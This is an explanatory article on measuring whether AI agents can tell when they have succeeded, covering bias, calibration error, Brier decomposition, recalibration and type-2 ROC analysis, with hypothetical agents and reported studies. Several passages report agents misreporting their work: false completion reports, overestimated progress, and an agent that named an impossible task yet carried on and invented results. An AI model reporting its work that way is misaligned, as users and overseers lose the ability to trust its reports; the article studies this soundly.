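# Measuring whether AI agents know when they have succeeded, without statistical artifacts

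## What it means for an agent to know whether it succeeded

Self-assessment in AI agents is an agent's own judgment of whether it will complete a task or has completed it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a working definition of an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services, and sending messages to other agents. After finishing a task, an agent usually reports how it went, and people act on the report. How informative these reports are can be measured, but it is easy to measure incorrectly, because a self-assessment score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the agent tells its good work from its bad.

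The methods for measuring whether an agent knows it succeeded come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to people's reports of them. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) traces the use of confidence ratings back to Peirce and Jastrow in 1885. (Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.) By 1911 Henmon had found that confidence generally rises with accuracy but is an unreliable guide to it. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning reported that the worst performers on several tests overrated themselves the most. Researchers have since argued about how much of that pattern is psychology and how much is a statistical artifact, meaning a pattern that the method of analysis would produce by itself, and evaluations of AI can produce the same artifact.

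### One task, from first step to verdict

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) opens with a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. She asks how likely the agent is to succeed. The estimate is 72% before any code exists, 78% partway through the work, and 92% once the agent has written its patch (the set of changes to the code), but the patch fails.

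One *run* covers everything the agent did here, from its first step to its final report. A second attempt at the same error would be a second run. The *success label* is the verdict of an outside check on the run. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of software tests. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents household chores in a simulator and took the label from the simulator's record of where objects such as the bread and the mop ended up. Where no such record exists, a person may have to decide, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) treats that person's verdict as another judgment that could be wrong. Every measure of self-assessment treats the label as correct, so mistakes in the label end up in the measure.

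The engineer's three percentages are *self-assessments*, meaning statements by the agent about whether it will succeed or has succeeded. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, a separate copy of the same model gives the estimate. After the run, that copy sees the task, the patch and the code, but not the work that led to the patch. In Yang and colleagues' simulator, the agent that acts also reports, and it can see its full history. Both designs are reasonable, but they test somewhat different things.

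A self-assessment made before the run can help decide whether to start. Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating copy read the code but not change or run it, so it had to base its estimate on how hard the task looked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls this kind of estimate in-advance confidence. For short tasks, the study set the reasoning allowance to zero, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning first, and its stated odds of success would not be a forecast.

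During the run, an estimate of success helps decide whether to continue, stop, or fetch a person. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call, on tasks with a budget of seventy calls. After the run, an estimate helps decide whether to accept the work. Estimates made before, during and after a run draw on different information but are checked against the same success label, so a researcher can compare them run by run. More information does not always improve the estimate. In the engineer's case, each new answer was further from the truth than the last.

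The form of the answer matters as much as its timing. A *probability* ("78%") can be checked against a success rate. A *rating*, such as 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, ranks runs but doesn't correspond to a particular success rate, so judging it too high requires a further assumption. Hedged wording ("I'm not sure") works like a coarse rating. A *yes/no claim* ("the bug is fixed") is the coarsest form and probably the most common in everyday use, since agents make it without being asked. False completion reports take this form, and they can have causes other than a mistaken judgment.

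Instead of asking the agent, researchers can also read the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible next words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that these probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. They are not self-assessments in the sense used here, because the agent never states them and the user never sees them.

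Confidence scores are also hard to compare between studies because they can refer to different things. Yang and colleagues ask an agent which requirements of the task it has met, and then how likely that list is to be exactly right. An agent that answers "none of them" with 95% confidence is therefore very confident that it has failed. In Kaddour and colleagues' design, 95% always means that the agent considers success likely.

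### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Psychophysics distinguishes a *type-1* judgment, which answers the task, from a *type-2* judgment, which is about whether that answer is right. If an agent has to decide whether a code change contains a bug, "it does" is the type-1 judgment and "I am 80% sure" is the type-2 judgment. A researcher scores the type-1 judgment by whether the code has a bug, and the type-2 judgment by whether the agent's answer was correct. When the task is to write a patch, the patch is the type-1 answer, and "this patch works" is a type-2 judgment if it comes from the agent that wrote it. The same sentence is a type-1 answer if it comes from a reviewer whose whole task is to judge patches.

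Type-2 judgments have three properties that are easy to confuse. *Bias* is how high or low the self-assessments are overall, compared with the actual success rate. *Sensitivity* is how well they separate the agent's successes from its failures, whatever their overall level. It can be measured as the probability that a randomly drawn success got a higher self-assessment than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half; chance gives 50%. *Efficiency* is sensitivity relative to what the agent's performance on the underlying task would allow.

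Imagine three agents on the bug-spotting task, each of which gives the right answer on 60 changes out of 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments | 100% on every success, 99% on every failure | 60% on every run | Average 40%, slightly higher on successes |
| Bias | +39.6 points | 0 | −20 points |
| Sensitivity (pairs in the right order) | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| Efficiency | Above the usual ceiling | None | Full |

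Agent A's pattern of answers comes from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). The agent has perfect sensitivity, because reading 100% as "right" and 99% as "wrong" sorts every run correctly. But it is also severely biased, because it reports 99% confidence in answers that are all wrong. Fleming and Lau describe a milder case, in which a person reports 90% confidence on correct answers and 80% on errors but gets 60% right.

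Agent B, by contrast, states 60% confidence in every answer, and 60% of its answers are right. Its average confidence therefore equals its success rate, and it has perfect *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed success rates at each level of confidence. But because it states the same confidence every time, its confidence doesn't distinguish the forty wrong answers from the right ones.

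An agent that gets only 60 answers out of 100 right has little evidence for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so Agent C's 58% is better than it looks. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case, in which someone guesses at random on a two-way task. Half the answers are right by luck, and nothing in the evidence could distinguish them from the errors. In the standard model, evidence for the two alternatives follows two bell curves of equal width, and the agent picks the likelier side. An ideal judge of its own answers would then put about 58% of pairs in the right order at 60% correct, and about 86% at 90% correct. By that standard, Agent C uses all the evidence it has, even though its confidence is low.

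If Agent C were given easier code, got 90 right, and ordered 75% of pairs correctly, its sensitivity would rise but its efficiency would fall. Agent A exceeds the ceiling, which is possible only if it learned something after it answered, for instance by running the code.

Bias and sensitivity are also separate in real agents. Yang and colleagues tested eight current models and found that stated confidence generally exceeded accuracy. Yet for every model and every kind of report, correct reports tended to get higher confidence than incorrect ones, in anywhere from 53% of pairs (barely above chance) to 93%. Barkan and colleagues, who tested older models and used coding tasks, also found that every model was overconfident and that most distinguished successes from failures better than chance.

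A single run cannot show any of this. The engineer's agent said 92% and failed, but an agent whose 92% estimates are perfectly calibrated will still fail on eight such runs in a hundred. A single overall self-rating is also insufficient. If an agent rates itself 9 out of 10 at coding and does badly on a test, the gap could come from general optimism or from an inability to recognize its own errors, and we cannot tell which from the rating alone. Fleming and Lau raise this objection to Kruger and Dunning's method. Separating the two explanations takes many runs, each with its own self-assessment and label.

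### A functional sense of awareness

Papers on this subject freely use words like "self-awareness", but the measurements can support such words only in a functional sense. In that sense, an agent is aware of its success to the extent that its reports carry information about whether it succeeded. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), points out that consciousness may not be required for metacognition. Servajean and Servajean call their approach "strictly instrumental and outcome-oriented" and leave open whether a model really monitors itself or imitates people who do.

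The restriction is needed because sensitivity does not establish whether someone had an experience. Fleming and Lau describe a person who hallucinates a target and reports it with high confidence. The report is wrong and the confidence misplaced, so measured sensitivity is low, even though the person plainly had a vivid experience. If the measure cannot settle this question for a human, it is unlikely to settle it for a language model.

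A functional definition also leaves out what the agent does with the information. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built tasks with a hidden obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Their baseline agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but in only 26 did it also stop, give the correct reason and invent no result. These tasks test whether an agent notices that a job is impossible, rather than whether it can do a possible one. Still, they show that an agent can state a problem correctly and carry on regardless. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of self-awareness. Under the narrower functional definition, the agent had the information, since it reported the problem, but failed to act on it.

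### What users do with self-assessments

People who work with agents gradually stop checking everything. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they are still watching but choose when to step in. Checking also takes time. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites one study in which checking took 22.4% of session time, and another that links repeated exposure to agent-written code with more approvals and fewer review comments. If people check only part of the work, they need a way to choose which part, and the agent's self-assessment is an obvious candidate. Two papers, one by Servajean and Servajean and one by Kaddour and colleagues, propose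 sending outputs with low estimates of success to human reviewers.

Suppose such a user has 100 answers from each of the three imagined agents and time to check forty, starting with the lowest self-assessments. With Agent A, the user finds all forty errors. Agent B's self-assessments are all tied, so the user has to choose answers at random and finds sixteen errors on average. Agent C's self-assessments are slightly informative, which raises the average to about nineteen. Bias doesn't affect these figures, because they depend only on the order of the self-assessments.

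Suppose instead that the user follows a fixed rule and accepts anything above 95%. The user then accepts all forty of Agent A's errors unchecked and reviews every one of Agent B's answers. A user who had seen enough of Agent A's record could raise the cutoff to 99.5% and separate its errors from its correct answers, but no cutoff would do this for Agent B. This is a reason to care more about sensitivity than about bias, if someone has the labelled runs needed to find the right cutoff. Often nobody does, and people take the stated confidence at face value.

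Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with half the tasks within each model's ability. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high, so they tended to accept too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mostly because they declined more contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which contracts they could fulfil.

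## Bias: calibration and overconfidence scores

The simplest score for bias is *mean overconfidence*, which is the average stated probability minus the success rate. An agent that states 72% on average and succeeds on 40% of its runs has a mean overconfidence of +0.32. A negative value means the agent is underconfident.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in mean overconfidence. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its runs, and estimates a 0% chance of success on every run that succeeds and 100% on every run that fails. Its mean overconfidence is zero, although every estimate is as wrong as possible. A user can learn from mean overconfidence how much to raise or lower an agent's estimates overall, but not whether any particular estimate is informative.

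*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, avoids the cancelling by comparing confidence with success separately at each level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher sorts the runs by stated confidence into bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps:

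ECE = sum over bins of (share of runs in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task it fails and 0% on every task it completes has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1, the worst possible value. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the mean overconfidence, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

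ECE depends partly on the choice of bins. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test changed by up to about 13% of its value between ten bins and twenty. Chance also raises ECE, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling out. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a hundred runs spread evenly over stated confidences of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, such a model would get an ECE of about 0.07 on average.

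### A low error without self-knowledge

Two new hypothetical agents, A and B, each succeed on 40 of 100 runs. Agent A reports 40% confidence that it succeeded on every run, while Agent B reports 90% on each of its successes and 60% on each of its failures.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments | 40% on every run | 90% on successes, 60% on failures | 100% on successes, 0% on failures |
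| Mean overconfidence | 0 | +0.32 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (pairs in the right order) | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Agent A has a perfect ECE but no sensitivity, because it says 40% on all hundred runs, much as the bug-spotting agent always said 60%. Agent B's ECE is 0.40, because its confidence is 10 points too low on the 40% of runs that succeed and 60 points too high on the 60% that fail (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6). But B always says 90% when it succeeds and 60% when it fails, so anyone who has seen a few of its results can use its confidence to tell every success from every failure. Relabelling can't make A's confidence useful in this way, because all hundred runs would get the same new number.

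This weakness of ECE is well known. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that ignore their input, and Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two hypothetical models much like A and B and concludes that ECE ranks the wrong one higher. A low ECE shows that an agent's confidence scores match its success rates, but an agent can achieve this by knowing only how often it succeeds overall.

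### The Brier score and its three terms

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 90% gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the run succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an agent gets its best (lowest) expected score by stating what it believes. If the agent thinks its chance of success is p but states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. An agent that can tell some of its successes from its failures therefore gets a worse Brier score if it always states its average success rate, but its ECE does not get worse. Being a proper scoring rule also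 makes the Brier score a candidate reward for training agents.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + base rate

The *calibration* term resembles ECE but squares the gaps. It is the squared difference between each stated probability and the success rate observed at that probability, averaged over runs. The *resolution* term is the squared difference between the success rate at each stated probability and the overall success rate, also averaged over runs. It is large when success rates differ widely across stated probabilities, and it lowers the score. The *base-rate* term is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert say it does not depend on the quality of the forecasts.

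For Agent A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and for Agent B it is 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, offers a more intuitive way to get the same numbers. The method replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed when the agent stated it, then scores the agent again. The calibration term is the resulting drop in the score. B's score falls from 0.22 to 0, so its whole score was due to miscalibration, while A's stays at 0.24. Resolution is how much lower the new score is than the score for always stating the overall success rate. It is 0.24 for B, the maximum possible with a 40% success rate, and zero for A.

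The undivided score is much less informative. Agent B beats Agent A by only 0.02. If B had said 70% on its failures instead of 60%, its score would have been 0.30, worse than A's, even though B would still have sorted every run correctly. The base-rate term also makes it risky to compare agents with different success rates. An agent that always states its own success rate has no sensitivity, but it gets 0.24 if it succeeds 40% of the time and 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

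*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus the Brier score as its overall measure of an agent's predictability. The paper describes its measures as independent of raw accuracy, but the score of the agent just described would rise from 0.76 to 0.91 simply because it got better at its tasks. Dividing resolution minus calibration by the base-rate term gives the *Brier skill score*, which is zero for that agent at any success rate. This score still mixes bias with sensitivity, so a researcher who wants to measure self-knowledge should report the terms separately.

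### Recalibration after the fact

Relabelling Agent B's two values is a simple case of *recalibration*, in which a researcher uses runs with known outcomes to correct an agent's stated probabilities. A common method is *Platt scaling*. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the researcher leaves the model itself alone and fits a logistic curve with two parameters on data held back for the purpose. For a stated probability q, the curve is:

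corrected log-odds = a × (log-odds of q) + b

The log-odds of q are ln(q / (1 − q)). After correcting the log-odds, the researcher converts them back into a probability. The parameter b moves all the estimates up or down, and a spreads them out or draws them together. With a = 5 and b = −6.5, Agent B's 90% becomes about 99% and its 60% becomes about 1%. For Agent A, every choice of a and b turns 40% into a single number, and the best such number is 40%.

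Platt scaling cannot add sensitivity because it preserves order. As long as a is positive, a run with a higher stated probability also gets a higher corrected one, so the number of success–failure pairs in the right order does not change. Zhu and Ebert say the same of weather forecasts, where statistical correction can always restore calibration but cannot improve resolution. Fitting a separate curve for each type of task might improve the order across types, but the new information would come from the researcher's records of how hard each type is, not from the agent.

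The correction requires labelled runs, and Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the runs it will be applied to. A curve fitted on small bug fixes may be badly off when the same agent works on database migrations.

### When users take the number literally

A user who has no recalibration curve and takes an agent's stated probabilities at face value can lose more with a biased agent than with an ignorant one. Suppose an unnoticed failure costs $100 and a check, which always catches the failure in time, costs $50. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below 50%. A user who trusts Agent A's probabilities will check all 100 runs and pay $5,000. Agent B never reports a probability below 60%, so a user who trusts it will check nothing and pay $6,000 for the 60 failures. A user who has B's recalibration curve will check only those 60 runs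 and pay $3,000.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls measures of ranking less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. That seems right for someone using an agent for the first time, or choosing between agents based on the agents' own estimates of success. It is less convincing for a company that runs one agent thousands of times and records the results, because the company can easily use those records to correct the bias.

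### How biased current agents are

Yang and colleagues measured the ECE of their simulated household agents at successive stages of the same runs. Eight models each attempted the same 100 tasks, from simple gestures to chores with several goals. In about half the runs the simulator interfered, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding, so an agent could not assume its actions had worked. The researchers then applied a form of Platt scaling, always fitting the curve on some tasks and testing it on others.

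| ECE, in % | Before the run | Recalibrated | After the run | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 | 13.4 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
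| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 | 10.1 | 22.1 | 12.5 |

All eight models were better calibrated after the run than before it. Before starting, they generally expected to complete nearly everything, and they lowered that expectation as they worked. But they came to overestimate how much they had already done, by 11 to 22 percentage points late in a run. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this overestimate to actions that the agent counted as progress even though they changed nothing. In one case, a piece of bread fell to the floor, and the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. When agents revised their forecasts after such a false report of progress, their predicted final completion rose by 31 points on average, while the accuracy of the forecasts fell by 27.

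Recalibration removed most of the error in the forecasts. The remaining 7 to 13% is hard to interpret because, with a hundred reports per model, chance alone could produce much of it. When Gemini had to say whether its latest action had made progress, its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet recalibration lowered its ECE from 20% to 0.03%, the lowest in the study, because all its answers fell into a single bin close to its average accuracy, like Agent A's.

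In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied which conditions make agents overconfident. Their coding agent had to find and run a published specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA strands fold. They varied the information in the instructions, the use of reasoning, how strongly they asked the agent to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the underlying model, and ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. In half the combinations, the agent also had to predict its score. They define calibration error as the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by the difference between the specialist model's score and the language model's score by itself. This is a form of mean overconfidence rather than an ECE, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. It also excludes runs that hit the time limit, about a fifth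 of the total.

The agents overestimated their scores on average, and the smallest model did so the most. On the three tasks where the specialist was the stronger model, the average error was +0.09 for both the medium and the large Qwen model, while Claude Sonnet 5 slightly underestimated its scores, with an error of −0.02. Reasoning made almost no difference to the error. More information reduced it, and a full recipe for the task reduced it sharply. But a recipe also makes the result easier to predict. On one task, which involved galaxy images, every completed run with the recipe reached the specialist's score, so the outcome did not vary.

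Asking the agent more firmly to verify its work did not lower the error and hardly changed what it did. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format of its answer. When Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that scored the current answer against the reference solution, the medium Qwen model's error fell from +0.093 to +0.002, and Step-3.7-Flash's fell from +0.073 to +0.026. An agent with such a tool can simply repeat the score it receives. This makes its reports more trustworthy for users, but the improvement comes from the tool and is weak evidence of whether the agent could judge its work unaided.

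Bias has also changed over time without a matching change in sensitivity. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each run on two sets of tasks. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both sets. On simulated customer service tasks, they were also better at separating their successes from their failures. On general assistant tasks, which involved web browsing and files, this ability did not improve, and some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

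## Sensitivity: the type-2 ROC curve

So far, we have measured sensitivity as the share of success–failure pairs that an agent's ratings put in the right order. That share equals the area under the *type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. The curve also shows the results a user would get from each possible cutoff for accepting the agent's work.

### Building the curve

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and rates its confidence after each run as high, medium or low.

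| Confidence | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| Medium | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Low | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 40% |

A user who accepts only runs with a high rating accepts 24 of the 40 successes and 18 of the 60 failures. The *type-2 hit rate* is the share of successes the user accepts, here 0.6, and the *type-2 false-alarm rate* is the share of failures the user accepts, here 0.3. If the user also accepts runs with a medium rating, the hit rate rises to 0.9 (36 of 40) and the false-alarm rate to 0.7 (42 of 60). Both rates are 0 if the user accepts no runs and 1 if the user accepts all of them.

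To draw the curve, put the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, mark the points (0, 0), (0.3, 0.6), (0.7, 0.9) and (1, 1), and join them with straight lines. The area underneath, or *AUROC2*, is the sum of three strips, each a width times an average height:

AUROC2 = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.675

If the ratings were unrelated to success, equal shares of successes and failures would pass every cutoff. The points would then lie on the diagonal, and the area would be 0.5. The area is 1 when every success is rated higher than every failure. An area below 0.5 means that failures tend to get the higher ratings.

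Counting pairs gives the same result. The 40 successes and 60 failures make 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 1,224 pairs, the failure has it in 384, and the other 792 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,224 + 396) / 2,400 = 0.675. The two methods agree because each strip represents the failures with one rating. The middle strip is 0.4 wide because 24 of the 60 failures have a medium rating. Its average height of 0.75 is the share of successes rated higher than those failures (0.6) plus half the share rated the same (0.3 / 2). The area is therefore the chance that a random success has a higher rating than a random failure, with ties settled by a coin flip.

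Each rate is calculated within successes or failures alone, so the curve does not depend directly on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeded on only 10 of 100 tasks but spread its ratings over successes and failures in the same proportions as before, the curve would be identical. But a user who accepted only the highly rated runs would accept about 6 successes and 27 failures, so 18% of the accepted runs would be successes, down from 57%. The area under the curve measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures, but a user also needs the success rate to know how far to trust an accepted run.

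Simpler statistics mix sensitivity with bias. One is the correlation between being right and being confident. In the table, this correlation is 0.30 if only "high" counts as confident and 0.24 if "medium" counts too, although the runs and ratings are the same. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau argue that a person who rarely reports high confidence can get a low correlation for that reason alone. Another statistic, type-2 d′, assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width on right and wrong answers, which is false in the standard model. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated that an ideal judge with fixed evidence could score 0.40 or 0.95 on it, depending only on where the judge drew the lines between answers and between confidence levels. The type-2 ROC curve needs no assumption about the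 shape of the distributions.

### Shifts, ties and round numbers

Suppose that high, medium and low stand for stated probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%. The agent's average estimate is then 74%, against a success rate of 40%, and its ECE is 0.34. Subtracting 34 points from every estimate leaves 56%, 36% and 16%, and lowers the ECE to 0.02. As with Platt scaling, every run keeps its place in the order, so the curve and its area stay the same. The area can change only if the order of the runs changes. Training can change that order. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), it brought question-answering models of several sizes to an area of about 0.75.

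Calibration and sensitivity can also move in opposite directions. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a language model read finished agent runs and estimated whether each had succeeded. The method splits the claim "the agent did the task" into smaller claims, asks the model for its confidence in each, and multiplies them. Compared with asking directly, the method cut the ECE on Claude Code's coding runs from 0.19 to 0.11, but it also lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.64 to 0.54.

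A shift in ratings leaves the area unchanged only if the scale has enough levels to keep different ratings distinct. Suppose the agent in the table becomes less confident and lowers each rating by one step where it can. High becomes medium and medium becomes low, but low stays the same because it is already the bottom of the scale. Runs previously rated medium and low now share a rating, so the curve loses its point at (0.7, 0.9) and the area falls from 0.675 to 0.65.

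Ties matter more than this small drop suggests. Counting a tie as half assumes that the agent could not have ranked the two runs. If it had ranked them on a finer scale, the area could have been anywhere from 0.51, with every tied pair in the wrong order, to 0.84, with every tied pair in the right order. Some recalibration methods also create ties. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried one that replaces all the estimates in a bin with a single success rate. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on a multiple-choice test, it reduced the ECE from 0.076 to 0.004 but also reduced the area from 0.81 to 0.58.

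A finer confidence scale helps only if the agent uses the extra values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale with 101 values, and the models used between 15 and 28 of them. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions. A curve built from such ratings has a few corners joined by long straight lines, and its true shape between the corners is unknown.

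A yes/no claim is the extreme case, giving a single point and an area of (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. If the agent in the table claimed success only on its high-confidence runs, its area would be 0.65. If it also claimed success on the medium-confidence runs, its area would be 0.60. The same formula applies to studies that report only the difference between the two rates. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models each reviewed 2,180 implementations of code changes, half of them wrong. The more lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the stricter models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the difference between the two acceptance rates was at most 0.15, which corresponds to an area of at most 0.575, so the models differed greatly in bias but hardly at all in their ability to tell correct code from wrong code.

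### Coding agents before, during and after a run

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues applied this measure to full agent runs. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three leading models of the time attempted every task, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. Separate copies of the same models, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each run. The researchers collected the after-run estimates in two ways, by asking whether the patch was correct and by telling the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

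| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Area before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Area after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Area after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

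All three models were heavily overconfident under every version of the question. The areas under the curve were between 0.51 and 0.64, so recalibration would not have made the estimates very useful. After the run, Gemini gave nearly every patch close to a 100% chance of success, so its estimates could hardly separate good patches from bad ones.

Agreement among the models also didn't make their predictions reliable. Before the run, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The models' average estimates ranged from 64% to 99%, so they probably agreed more because they all tended to overestimate success than because they had the same evidence.

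Surprisingly, each model had a larger area under the curve before the run than after it, although the agent had strictly less information before the run. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that agents who see a finished patch judge how plausible it looks instead of how hard the task is. In one task, the code had to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the run, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After the run, it saw a tidy patch and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

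The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and all three would point the same way a quarter of the time by chance if there were no real effect. Yang and colleagues found the reverse with their household agents, where all eight models judged the final outcome more accurately after the run than before it. Those agents had watched the effects of their own actions, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read a patch. Judging after the run may help mainly when the agent has had feedback from its environment.

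Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates from before and after the run. Taking the higher of the two gave the largest areas in the study for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overconfidence. Taking the lower one gave a smaller ECE than the estimate after the run but ranked the runs no better. The higher estimate is therefore better for choosing which patches to check first, but the lower one is better if the percentages will be taken literally.

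The agents' confidence fell during the runs. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, which was below the actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the two groups' averages stayed within five points of each other, so the decline would be little help to a user deciding whether to stop a run. For GPT, the ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first checkpoint and the last, but the area under the curve was 0.53 at both.

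However, Gemini's area rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the runs, so its later estimates may have contained some information. Claude's drops in confidence correlated weakly with the outcome, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as a partial exception. But the correlation was the opposite of what a user would need, because Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points).

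### Separating a shift from a signal

Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The ECE doesn't show whether the agents got better at distinguishing patches that work from patches that fail, because when most patches fail, an agent can improve its calibration by lowering its confidence in all of them.

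Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how much the agent's confidence in each patch fell from the ordinary prompt to the bug-finding one, and averaged the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. A general shift towards pessimism would lower confidence equally in both groups, whereas finding real faults should lower it more for the patches that failed.

| Average drop in confidence | On successes | On failures | p-value of the difference |
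|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the estimates. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error far more, to an ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, and the areas under the curve rose by 0.06 and 0.09. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the prompt gave these two models a better signal. That may be right, but neither difference is statistically significant. If the prompt had no selective effect, a difference as large as Claude's would still occur about 9% of the time.

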